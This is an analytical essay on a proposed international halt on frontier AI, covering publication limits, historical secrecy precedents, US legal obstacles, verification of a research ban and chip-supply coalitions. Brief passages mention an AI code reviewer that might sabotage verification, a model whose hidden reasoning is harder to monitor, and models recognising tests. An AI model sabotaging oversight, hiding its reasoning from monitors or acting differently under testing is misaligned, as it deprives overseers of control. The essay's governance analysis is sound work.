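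Start-ups also publish little. The blog (Roughly) Daily quotes a Science article about a July 2026 preprint on AI companies worth more than $1 billion. More than half of them had never led a scientific paper, and together they accounted for one in every 1,000 AI papers published in 2025. These figures are weak evidence about frontier methods in particular, because they also cover start-ups that only apply AI to other fields.

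The total number of AI publications is still growing, so companies may be withholding a fairly small but important part of the research. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), which analyses 11 years of papers from five leading conferences, suggests that companies may have become more reluctant to publish the work closest to applications.

Plenty of useful capability research is still public. DeepSeek has described its training methods in detail, and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes its data and code along with its models. Stanford HAI reports that one of these models, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, and attributes this to careful pruning and selection of the training data. An enforced publication ban would therefore remove from public view a great deal of research that is still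 published despite commercial secrecy.

Restricting publication would not stop companies from using what they discover. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic have unreleased models far more capable than their public ones. Withholding models may become more common. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave a clear view on what companies would do with models that can carry out AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and only a fifth expected a public release.

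There is little evidence on how long a withheld method stays secret. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how the model was trained. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar results on many tests, and published its training method. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek may not have rediscovered the method entirely independently.

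Scher thinks that if the leading groups neither published nor leaked their methods, everyone else would have to rely on the open-source community's knowledge, which he estimates is perhaps several months behind. He adds that algorithmic secrets are hard to protect because they are often small pieces of knowledge. An engineer who changes jobs may be able to carry one in her head. But these estimates come from a period when researchers everywhere were free to look for the same idea. Under a research ban, fewer people would be looking, so a secret could last longer.

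### Whom publication helps

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examine when publishing AI research does more to help people misuse it than to help others prevent the misuse. How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they have the skill and resources to use it. For defenders, it also depends on whether a defence exists and how much it costs to put in place.

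Software flaws are the classic case for openness. Attackers can often find a flaw on their own, and once the software's maker knows about it, the maker can usually write a fix within weeks and send it to users over the internet. Nuclear engineering is the opposite, because publishing a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

Shevlane and Dafoe think openness is less suitable for AI research than for software flaws, because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. They cite criminals who used synthetic speech to imitate a company's chief executive on the phone. People have good reason to trust familiar voices, and a software update can't change that habit. Programs that detect AI output offer limited protection, since attackers can use them to learn how to evade detection. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would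 make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

Publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what is released. A new insight helps strong teams that narrowly missed it, code helps weaker teams, and model weights help people who cannot afford the training run.

In February 2019 OpenAI published the method behind GPT-2 but withheld the weights of the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Anyone with the paper and enough computing power could replace those weights, and by August two master's students at Brown University had trained and released their own version.

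The analysis covers deliberate misuse such as fraud and disinformation, so it needs some changes before it can apply to a halt. The "attackers" would be anyone who would build a forbidden system, including people who mean no harm, and the main defence would be a reliable way to align that system. If no such method exists, as Scher and colleagues believe, the balance looks more like that of nuclear engineering.

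Publication limits would probably do little to slow a large state programme, which could hire people able to rediscover most results. They would mainly slow smaller companies, poorer states and private groups. These groups are also the most likely to work with only a few dozen chips, too few for satellites to find, so publication limits could be useful where chip monitoring is weakest.

Researchers often defend publishing a result by saying that someone else would soon publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument and say researchers should ask which rule they would want the whole field to follow. For an individual researcher this is a moral exercise, but an agreement that bound most of the field would put the rule into practice.

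Publication limits could also backfire, because governments learn from open papers what laboratories are working on. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* called models that companies use only internally "a big risk factor" because they leave outsiders with less information. If a ban covered publication but not research, dangerous work might continue and be harder to detect.

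A research ban makes publication limits less necessary, because a researcher who obeys the ban has no forbidden results to publish. The limits would still matter for papers from countries outside the agreement, for people who defy the ban and post their results, and for researchers who find a forbidden method by accident during permitted work. Article IX of the draft requires each state to set up a secure system for reporting and containing such accidental discoveries.

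### How long earlier restrictions held

Scher and colleagues list several American laws as precedents for controlling dangerous knowledge. These laws show that a government can set up such controls, but they have had mixed success in containing the knowledge.

#### Nuclear weapons

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about how to make nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning it is secret by default, even when private citizens come up with it on their own. The rule did not stop other governments from developing these weapons. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 with the help of spies, and a two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1955, three years after the United States. Britain, China and France all had hydrogen bombs by 1968.

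The general public took longer to learn the main principle of the hydrogen bomb, which stayed out of print for about 28 years. In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland worked it out from interviews and unclassified sources and wrote an article for The Progressive, a magazine in Wisconsin. In March a federal judge blocked publication in *United States v. The Progressive*, but the order kept the principle out of print for only six more months. The government gave up in September, after a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the article appeared in November.

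An experiment at the Livermore weapons laboratory in the 1960s suggests that secrecy was not the main barrier even to building an atomic bomb. The laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design one from public sources, and in less than three years they produced a design that experts thought would work. To build it, they would still have needed plutonium, which is very difficult to make or buy.

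Controls on fissile material prevented much of the spread of nuclear weapons that people credit secrecy with preventing. Chips would play the role of plutonium in an AI agreement, but controlling them would offer less assurance. Better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given AI capability, while even a very skilled designer still needs kilograms of plutonium to make a bomb.

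#### Cryptography

In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, invented the encryption method now called RSA. The agency kept it secret, but three researchers at MIT invented it again in 1977. In 1974 IBM researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, and kept it secret at the request of the US National Security Agency. This secret lasted much longer, until academics published the method in about 1990. Few people outside governments worked on ciphers in the 1970s, which probably helps to explain the delay.

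The United States also classed encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. One gap in the rules was that exporters needed a licence for source code on a disk but not for the same code printed in a book. The government took most commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996 and relaxed the remaining controls in 2000.

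The export rules delayed strong encryption products abroad much more than they delayed knowledge of how to make them. For years American companies sold weakened versions of their software abroad, so many ordinary users had poor encryption, even though foreign experts knew the whole time how strong encryption worked.

#### Patents

Since 1951 the US government has been able to order patent applicants to keep their inventions secret. More than 5,000 such orders are in force. Scher and colleagues note that hundreds have concerned cryptography. In 1978 the computer scientist George Davida received a secrecy order for a cipher device, but the government withdrew it within months, after academics protested.

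Outsiders can't easily judge how well these orders work, because successful ones leave no public evidence. The orders also apply only to people who seek a patent, so they don't cover researchers who simply post a paper, which is the usual way to announce a new method in AI.

#### H5N1 influenza

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In December a US advisory board asked the journals Science and Nature to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The board reversed itself in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, voting unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's. Both were in print by the end of June.

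The dispute delayed publication by about half a year. One difficulty was that nobody had a system for sending the full details to the health officials and scientists who needed them while keeping them from everyone else. The board also stepped in late, after both teams had finished their experiments and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. Preventing the virus from being created would have required reviewing the experiments before they began.

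Secrecy alone did not keep a determined government from getting the knowledge in any of these cases. Delays were longest when few people worked in the field, which is no longer true of AI. But a review of known cases is biased towards failures of secrecy, since it would leave out any secret that nobody has rediscovered or leaked.

### Legal obstacles

In the United States, the First Amendment makes publication the hardest thing to restrict. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, an order that stops someone from publishing at all. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying such an order. The judge in the Progressive case thought an article about the hydrogen bomb did justify one. No higher court ruled on his decision, so it is still unclear whether the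 "born secret" rule can lawfully cover a private citizen's own ideas.

Code also has some protection. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that requiring the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing an encryption program was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the ruling, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech, though it left room for regulation on national security grounds.

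An international agreement would not remove this obstacle. Since *Reid v. Covert*, a 1957 Supreme Court case, American courts have accepted that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights. The US might therefore promise a publication ban that its own courts would not enforce. China's government faces much less resistance from its courts, and Chinese negotiators might wonder whether the US could keep its promise.

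The US government has more freedom to regulate conduct than speech. A ban on certain experiments, or on training runs above a certain size, applies to what people do with computers, so it would probably be easier to defend. The government can also classify research that it pays for and attach conditions to grants. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries begin with the funding and publication of research, and in the US, funding would be easier to control than publication.

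Teaching falls somewhere between speech and conduct. In 2010 the US Supreme Court upheld a law against giving training or expert advice to designated terrorist organisations, even when the advice concerned peaceful activities. Courts might similarly uphold a ban on training the staff of a known illegal AI project, but a ban on university lectures about methods already in textbooks would be much harder to justify.

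Existing US export rules would not be enough to restrict AI research and its publication. They treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export, but they largely exempt published information and basic university research.

### Alignment research and the edge of a narrow ban

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is controversial. They expect the damage outside AI to be negligible, although the ban may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". The most serious harm may be to alignment research. One of their suggested conditions for ending the halt is an alignment field with a record of success over several years, so rules that hold the field back would also prolong the halt.

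Article VIII exempts applied research but does not mention alignment research. The drafters clearly want alignment research to continue, since the earlier treaty text invites states to fund it. Much of it could proceed under the ban, including tests of existing models and research into how they work. But understanding a model better often shows researchers how to improve it. In 2022, for instance, Daniel Fu and colleagues wanted to know why certain alternatives to the transformer performed worse. They borrowed a test from Anthropic's interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of models, and used what they learned to design a stronger alternative called H3.

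Reinforcement learning from human feedback mixes alignment and capability even more closely. People compare pairs of a model's answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method in 2017, partly as safety research, to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. In 2022 OpenAI applied it to language models. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

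A reviewer in 2017 would have seen simulated robots and simple video games and probably approved the work. By 2022 the same line of research had produced a model that was more useful than GPT-3 despite being more than a hundred times smaller, which looks like the dramatic reduction in compute that the first category describes. The research had also made the model better at doing what people asked, and a reviewer could not have approved one effect without the other.

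Applied research raises a similar problem. In February 2024 DeepSeek published a paper on a model for solving math problems. Mathematics is a specific application, so the work might well have qualified for the exemption. But the paper also introduced GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that needs fewer computing resources, and a year later DeepSeek used it to train R1, its general reasoning model. An inspector could have recognized that the paper was relevant to general models only by examining its method rather than its stated purpose.

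The third example is a method that makes models harder to monitor. OpenAI's Astra reportedly uses "recurrent depth", according to Mint's *Caution*, an opinion column from September 2026. The technique makes reasoning more efficient because the model does not spell it out in human language. OpenAI said it was less able to monitor Astra than the previous model. Under a halt, there would be good reason to ban further work on this technique. But to learn how to read such hidden reasoning, alignment researchers may need to train small models that use the technique, and their papers would explain how to build them.

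Scher and colleagues could reply that every law has borderline cases, and that their Research Controls division exists to answer researchers' questions about them. Parts of the boundary are fairly clear, since a reviewer can recognise the design of a faster AI chip or a method for training one model across many distant sites. The boundary is harder to draw for training methods for general-purpose models, where much alignment research also takes place. Scher concedes that it is inherently difficult to predict what a research project will lead to.

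A narrow ban would therefore miss some important methods, while a broad one would stop work that the halt is supposed to make time for. A possible compromise is to give alignment research controlled status, so that reviewers read the results and withhold the parts that would help someone build a stronger model. But that would keep some findings from alignment researchers elsewhere and give a small group of officials much influence over the field.

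Even a ban with unclear boundaries could slow progress considerably, because most researchers want to stay within the law and investors would leave. Scher informally guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the compute needed for a given capability would shrink by a factor of about 1.1 each year instead of 3. A hundredfold reduction would then take about 42 years instead of 4.2.

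That is probably too optimistic. Research rarely slows in proportion to the number of researchers who stop, since many of them duplicate each other's work. Those who continued illegally might also be unusually able or have government support.

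## Checking that banned research has stopped

A developer who breaks a training ban has to run hundreds or thousands of chips for days or months, but a banned experiment may need only a few chips for an afternoon. Its result may be an idea that a researcher can explain in one conversation. Scher, in a 2026 paper on how states could check compliance with a research ban, notes that chips and data centres are the only part of AI research with much physical presence. A nuclear weapons programme, by contrast, needs uranium, enrichment plants and test sites, any of which may reveal it.

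Research is also harder to judge than a training run, even once inspectors have found it. They can calculate how many FLOP a training run used and compare that with the limit, but no such number separates a banned experiment from a permitted one. Someone has to read the code or the plan and decide what the experiment is for.

Missing publications would not help much either in detecting secret research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from American and British journals, and he correctly concluded that a bomb project was under way. Under a research ban, however, papers on better training methods would disappear even if everybody complied.

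Scher lists 28 possible measures and groups them by target. Eight are for finding covert projects, 12 for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking what known chips are doing, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. He says five of the 28, such as teaching researchers the rules, are not verification in the usual sense.

### How many people inspectors would have to watch

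Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 contributors credited on six major models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, then raised the total to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that don't publish lists of contributors. Far fewer people may be essential. David Luan, who headed an AI research lab at Amazon, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model.

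Wider definitions quickly become unmanageable. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and people with at least basic technical knowledge of AI may number in the tens of millions. If inspectors interviewed everyone twice a year and each team did 200 interviews a year, they would need 50 teams for the company staff and 700 for the conference attendees, which governments could afford. Interviewing 10 million people would take 100,000 teams.

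A list would also go out of date. It would name the people most able to improve today's methods, but many of their careers would end during a halt lasting decades, and students would keep learning the basics.

Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut effort to 1–10% of its former level. He calls this speculative, offers no calculation for it, and says it depends on how credible enforcement is. States therefore can't use the guess to justify weak verification, because more researchers would carry on if they expected to get away with it. Even if the guess is right and effort is proportional to headcount, 50 to 500 of the 5,000 researchers would still be at work, possibly more than the number Luan would trust to build a frontier model.

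### Five ways of checking

Article IX of the MIRI draft makes each state's own authorities the first to enforce the research limits. A domestic agency would keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, tell them what the limits are, and punish violations. Because rivals will not trust each other to do this, the US and China would also interview researchers, monitor where they work and live, and place auditors in selected organisations. Article X deals with whistleblowers.

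#### Whistleblower rewards and asylum

Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert projects. He models the rewards on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties that result from their tips and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Article X of the draft cancels any confidentiality agreement that would prevent disclosure and requires states to offer informants and their families asylum. A secret government laboratory would probably never pay a fine, so the coalition would need its own fund to reward people who report one, and asylum might matter more to them than money.

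*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined a random sample of well-known whistleblower cases from 1978 to 2020. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and at least 87% seemed to act partly for moral reasons. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. Where the wrongdoing was continuous and had a known end date, it lasted a median of three years. Three years would be far too late to stop a hidden training run, but might be soon enough to stop a small team making gradual progress.

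These figures probably overstate how well whistleblowing works, because the sample contains only people who succeeded in exposing something. Most of the cases also involved organisations with more than 10,000 employees, while a hidden research team might have a dozen.

An insider must also know enough to recognise a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors ask employees to check their employer's declarations against what they know. They also warn that a state might block or alter a whistleblower's messages. Staff could avoid this by visiting an inspectors' office, as they propose, but such visits would be impractical at companies the size of TSMC or Amazon's cloud division, which have about 100,000 employees each.

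Somebody then has to sort the tips. The SEC received about 24,980 in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. An office monitoring AI research might receive fewer, but they would be harder to assess, and rival governments could send false ones.

#### Interviews with researchers

An interviewer could ask what a researcher has worked on since the ban began, then compare the answer with employment records and colleagues' accounts. This might expose a leading specialist whose new job makes no sense, or several who have moved to the same remote town. It would miss researchers who are not on the interview list and people who lie well.

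Under Article IX, the researcher's home state may oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. If that state is running the secret project, its oversight will also make it harder for the researcher to speak. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates interviews as highly feasible within a year and proposes neutral venues and safety guarantees, but a researcher whose relatives are still in the home state may not feel safe in any venue.

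Scher would also fund research into lie detection, although scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Because violators would be rare, most of the people a test flagged could be innocent. Suppose 100 of the 70,000 conference attendees were breaking the ban, and a test caught 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of everyone else. It would flag 80 violators and about 7,000 innocent people. Inspectors could use such a result to decide whom to interview again, but it could not justify an accusation.

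#### Resident auditors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors full-time at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Auditors at a former AI laboratory could likewise attend meetings and talk to staff every day. They might notice a team with no obvious purpose, or an engineer who avoids questions about her work, even if the company's documents look normal.

Auditors would miss work that staff do at home. They would also need enough skill to recognise a new training method, so governments would have to recruit them from the small group of experts they want to watch. A Chinese auditor at OpenAI, or an American one at DeepSeek, would also learn many secrets about permitted work.

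#### AI-assisted code review

Using an AI system to do the reading could avoid some of that exposure. It would go through an organisation's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only possible violations to inspectors, for example that "this code implements a novel training algorithm". It could read far more than a human auditor and might find a banned method inside an ordinary product.

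Inspectors would have to make sure that the reviewing system receives all the code and that nobody can trick it into approving banned work. Scher adds that they would also need to know that the system is not itself trying to sabotage verification. Chip records could help inspectors detect code withheld from review. If every job on a monitored cluster had to match approved code, staff could run unapproved code only on hidden chips.

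#### Pre-publication review

A group that intends to cheat will not submit its paper, so review before publication mainly catches honest researchers who have done banned research by accident. Automated classifiers could keep the review short. But computer scientists often develop their code in public repositories, so those in high-risk fields would have to keep their code private long before they had a paper to submit.

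Scher also proposes that laboratories register research plans in advance, which makes banned work harder to excuse. A laboratory that has done such work either received approval by mistake or didn't register it, and failing to register is a clear violation whatever the research was about.

### A secret state programme, a known company and a rogue academic

Scher has three main violators in mind. The table gives a rough judgement of how the five methods would work against each of them.

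| Method | Secret state programme | Known company | Rogue academic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Among the best chances, if an insider can get a message out | Good, because many employees would know | Poor if the person works alone |
| Interviews | Some chance, but the state can prepare its staff | Good at finding inconsistencies | Poor unless the person is on the list |
| Resident auditors | None at an unknown site | Good for organised work | None outside audited workplaces |
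| AI-assisted code review | None at an unknown site | Good for code on company systems | None on a private computer |
| Pre-publication review | None | Catches accidents | None if the person ignores the rules |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective at detecting a secret state programme. Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence service would probably notice a project with many researchers and AI chips, but might miss a few people using ordinary hardware. Insiders have exposed secret agencies before, and three of Beri and Baker's 30 cases concern the US National Security Agency. But nearly three-quarters of their cases come from the United States, so they provide little evidence about what would happen in a country without a free press. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) finds it unclear how far even existing US law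 would protect whistleblowers inside a government-led project to build advanced AI.

A state team with a small hidden cluster might use monitored clusters to test its best ideas at a larger scale. If inspectors reviewed the methods used in every training run there, they could spot a method that nobody had seen before. Scher considers this check especially valuable, but it would fail if the state also had a large hidden data centre.

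A known company is much easier to check because it has a lawful business to protect. Besides using the five methods, inspectors could require at least five employees in different divisions to state regularly that no banned research is under way. They could also keep testing the company's models. Since training compute and methods would be frozen, the company would have to explain any improvement. Some models can now recognise when they are being tested, so a test score could justify an investigation but not prove a violation.

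Rogue academics who reject the ban on principle may reveal themselves by publishing results or organising meetings, and the IAEA already searches the scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work. Police could use sting operations to catch people looking for collaborators or chips. A careful person working alone would probably still go undetected. Scher expects such people to progress slowly, if at all, unless they find a new approach to AI. Inspectors are also least likely to detect research of that kind.

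### Surveillance of scientists

Article IX would allow inspectors to track people because of research they did when it was still legal. Scher's list also includes monitoring software on work computers, offices where researchers may not bring their own phones, and searches of property and files. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would monitor researchers' employment, and MIRI staff wrote both. The other six focus more on hardware, so they have less need to monitor researchers.

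The penalties could be severe. Scher and colleagues mention the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a possible template. Under that act, a person who shared nuclear secrets with treasonous intent could face death or imprisonment. Because it is unclear exactly what the ban would cover, heavy penalties would also discourage lawful research close to its limits, and a government could use that uncertainty to prosecute a scientist it disliked. Scher himself warns of political repression, excessive surveillance and the suppression of legitimate research.

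Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches, and that automated tools could pass material to a human only when they found something suspicious. These safeguards would restrain foreign inspectors more than a government that spies on its own citizens, and checking for banned research would give such a government a new justification for spying. States could rely mainly on whistleblowers, an approach he considers minimally invasive, but they would then be less likely to find a project whose members all stayed loyal.

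### Paying researchers to do other work

Governments can also make banned work less tempting by paying scientists to do other research. According to the Arms Control Association's *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*, governments feared after the Soviet Union collapsed that its weapons scientists would emigrate to countries seeking nuclear weapons. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to create the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which began operating in Moscow in March 1994 and paid these scientists to do civilian research. More than 76,000 experts at over 800 institutes took part over 25 years, according to ISTC's *Fact Sheet*. Another ISTC fact sheet puts total funding at more than $1.6 billion, or roughly $20,000 per person.

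The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) concluded that the centre had improved international security by giving scientists an alternative to designing weapons or selling their expertise. But most of these scientists still worked at weapons institutes, and the National Academies, the council's parent body, cautioned that they might be spending some of their time on weapons research. The centre's grants gave them a reason to stay at home but did not prove that they had stopped their old work.

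Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) as a precedent for monitoring researchers' jobs and whereabouts. Scientists applied for its grants voluntarily, so it is a better precedent for paying researchers than for monitoring them.

AI researchers would be much more expensive. Beri and Baker note that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has claimed Meta offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Paying 5,000 researchers $500,000 a year would cost $2.5 billion annually, more than the total the ISTC reports for its whole history. A coalition of the world's largest economies could afford this, but payment would work less well on people who want to build superintelligence because they believe in it.

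### When AI systems do the research

Whistleblowers and interviews can reveal banned research only if people take part in it. Once AI systems can do the work, a project may have very few potential informants. A secret data centre could then run both the experiments and the AI researchers that design them. Scher considers such data centres the hardest challenge for verification.

Many AI companies already use classifiers to search prompts and outputs for prohibited uses, and inspectors could use similar classifiers to look for banned research. But users might disguise their requests, and the search would have to cover virtually every relevant cluster. Restricting chips to approved models would require something like the digital locks on films and music, and those locks have a poor record.

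States could also try to prevent anyone from developing such models. Scher gives the example of a rule that would limit code to 5% of the training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research skill. But nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, so a low score might only mean that the testers failed to bring out its abilities.

Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring scientists. It would still raise privacy concerns, because classifiers that scan everything a model receives would also scan what its human users write.

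## Which countries must take part, and what follows a violation

Most of the checks described so far require inspectors to enter the country, which they can do only if its government has joined the agreement. The argument's first step is that limits must bind every actor capable of building the dangerous system. For now, that group is much smaller than all the world's states, because few have enough chips.

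### How far the followers lag

Scher and colleagues estimate that a partial halt would last about six months if only the US took part and a couple of years if both the US and China did. They base these estimates on 2025 data from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares the performance of AI models.

Other measurements support the first estimate. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. It had earlier estimated that open-weight models lagged by about three months on average, while the UK's AI Security Institute put their lag at four to eight months in December 2025. These figures predate most models released in 2026, so the gaps may have changed.

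The second estimate, that other countries would need a couple of years, is plausible even though anyone can download an open-weight model that is only a few months behind. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which would also have to stop. A developer elsewhere could start from the last models those companies released, but would need its own chips and staff to go further. The evidence for this estimate is still much weaker than for the six months.

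Neither estimate gives the time until someone builds superintelligence. A follower can often learn from the leader's papers or train on its models' output, but once it has caught up, it has nobody to copy. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long it would then take to reach superintelligence. The prospect of losing its lead may still deter a government from accepting limits. Sedensky (2026) reports in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks a slowdown would help China catch up.

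### The countries an agreement could not do without

MIRI's governance team argues that an agreement could work without every country joining. If the US, China and their close allies joined, no outside country could realistically make state-of-the-art AI chips. The coalition would need Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea because of their roles in the chip supply chain, and probably Japan, which makes important chipmaking equipment and materials.

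The agreement would also need to include every country that already has a large stock of chips. The United Arab Emirates, for example, makes no advanced chips but is building a very large AI campus with American ones. MIRI points out that chips wear out and become obsolete, so the stocks of countries outside the agreement would shrink, but that could take a long time. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 148 interruptions caused by faulty GPUs during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. If each faulty GPU had to be scrapped, about 6% of the chips would fail in a year at that rate, and half would still work after 11 years.

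Countries with few chips matter less at first. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a dangerous system takes 10^26 FLOP to train. At 40% utilisation, a country with 10,000 H100s would need about nine and a half months, while one with 1,000 would need almost eight years. But if the required compute fell threefold each year, a country that waited two years could train the system on 1,000 chips in less than 11 months. The number of countries the coalition has to worry about therefore grows as algorithms improve.

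Small risks from many countries also add up. If ten countries outside the agreement each had an independent 1% chance per year of building the system, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 10% in a year and 63% in ten years. The 1% figure is invented, but the example shows why a gap that seems tolerable in a two-year halt might be unacceptable in one that lasts decades.

A country can weaken the agreement without building AI itself. The problems MIRI lists include companies moving banned research abroad, researchers emigrating, and firms undercutting competitors bound by the rules. The draft would ban signatories' citizens and companies from assisting prohibited research anywhere in the world. MIRI would also give members access to the coalition's computing clusters and ban imports of AI services from countries that stayed out. It wants participation to become at least as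 wide as in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has about 190 parties.

The coalition could therefore start small, but it would have to keep dangerous quantities of chips out of every other country. This is a weaker requirement than universal membership, but it depends heavily on a few suppliers, who may not want the role. In late November 2026, the Dutch foreign minister said export controls were his country's own decision and opposed a US bill to tighten limits on sales of chipmaking equipment to China, according to elbalad.news' *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*, which relays the South China Morning Post.

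The US has already formed a supply-chain group, though for a different purpose. In mid-November it and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and the UAE, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands signed. China objected to closed groupings in the field, and a halt would need China in the group that controls the chips.

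### Why a state might cheat

The second step of the argument is that rivals need verification because they do not trust each other. A simple game illustrates this, in which two states, A and B, each decide whether to halt or to build the forbidden system in secret. Each cell gives A's payoff first, then B's, and higher numbers are better.

| | B halts | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
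| A builds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B halts, A gets 4 by building and 3 by halting. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by halting. Building is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both build and get 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had halted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose that other states detect a violation and stop it in time with probability p. The violator then gets the 3 it would have had under the halt, minus a penalty F. If B halts, building is worth this much to A on average:

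(1 − p) × 4 + p × (3 − F)

Halting is worth 3, so A does at least as well by halting if p ≥ 1/(1 + F). If a successful violation is worth G more than halting, instead of 1 more, the condition becomes p ≥ G/(G + F).

| Penalty F | Chance of being stopped needed if G = 1 | Chance of being stopped needed if G = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 91% |
| 3 | 25% | 77% |
| 9 | 10% | 53% |

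A severe penalty can make up for weak detection when the gain from a violation is modest, as it does for many ordinary crimes. It works less well for superintelligence, because a government that expected permanent military dominance would assign G a very high value and comply only if it was nearly certain to be stopped. The formula also assumes that a state that finishes the project escapes punishment altogether, which seems realistic if the project gives it the power it hoped for.

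The game changes if governments believe that they could not control what they built. Suppose A and B now each value a successful violation at 2 instead of 4. Each would then rather halt if the other halts, even without a penalty, but would still rather build if the other builds, because building would then yield 1 and halting 0. Halting is the better choice for A only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that B will halt too. Verification would then reassure governments that already wanted to comply.

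If both governments believed the system would kill everyone no matter who built it, neither would gain by building it, and they would hardly need to monitor each other. Scher and colleagues expect the political will for a halt to appear once leaders understand the danger, so they are partly counting on governments seeing less to gain from building the system. But leaders could agree that the danger is serious and still disagree about how great it is, and a government that thinks it is more careful than its rival may prefer to take the risk first.

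### Breakout time

The probability p in the game covers only violations that others stop before the system is finished. The breakout time, which runs from the decision to cheat to the finished system, must therefore be longer than the time others need to detect the violation, agree on a response and make it work.

Negotiators planned the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran around this idea. Before the deal, Iran could have produced enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb in two or three months. The deal extended that time to about a year by limiting Iran's centrifuges and its stock of uranium. Inspectors might have discovered a violation within days in either case, but the longer period gave other governments time to respond.

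An AI agreement could have excellent detection but a very short breakout time. The MIRI draft lets monitored data centres keep running existing models, so their chips stay in place and working. A government with 100,000 H100s at such a site could expel the inspectors and reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days, or in three days with a million chips. The other parties would know about the violation almost immediately, but sanctions would not have time to work.

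Breakout time depends on more than chip time. The government would also need a working training method, engineers with recent practice, and probably several attempts. A research ban would lengthen breakout time by making all of these harder to obtain, as well as by slowing algorithmic progress. But a government that planned its withdrawal could prepare much of this in secret before expelling inspectors. The draft's requirement of twelve months' notice before withdrawal helps only if the state complies with it.

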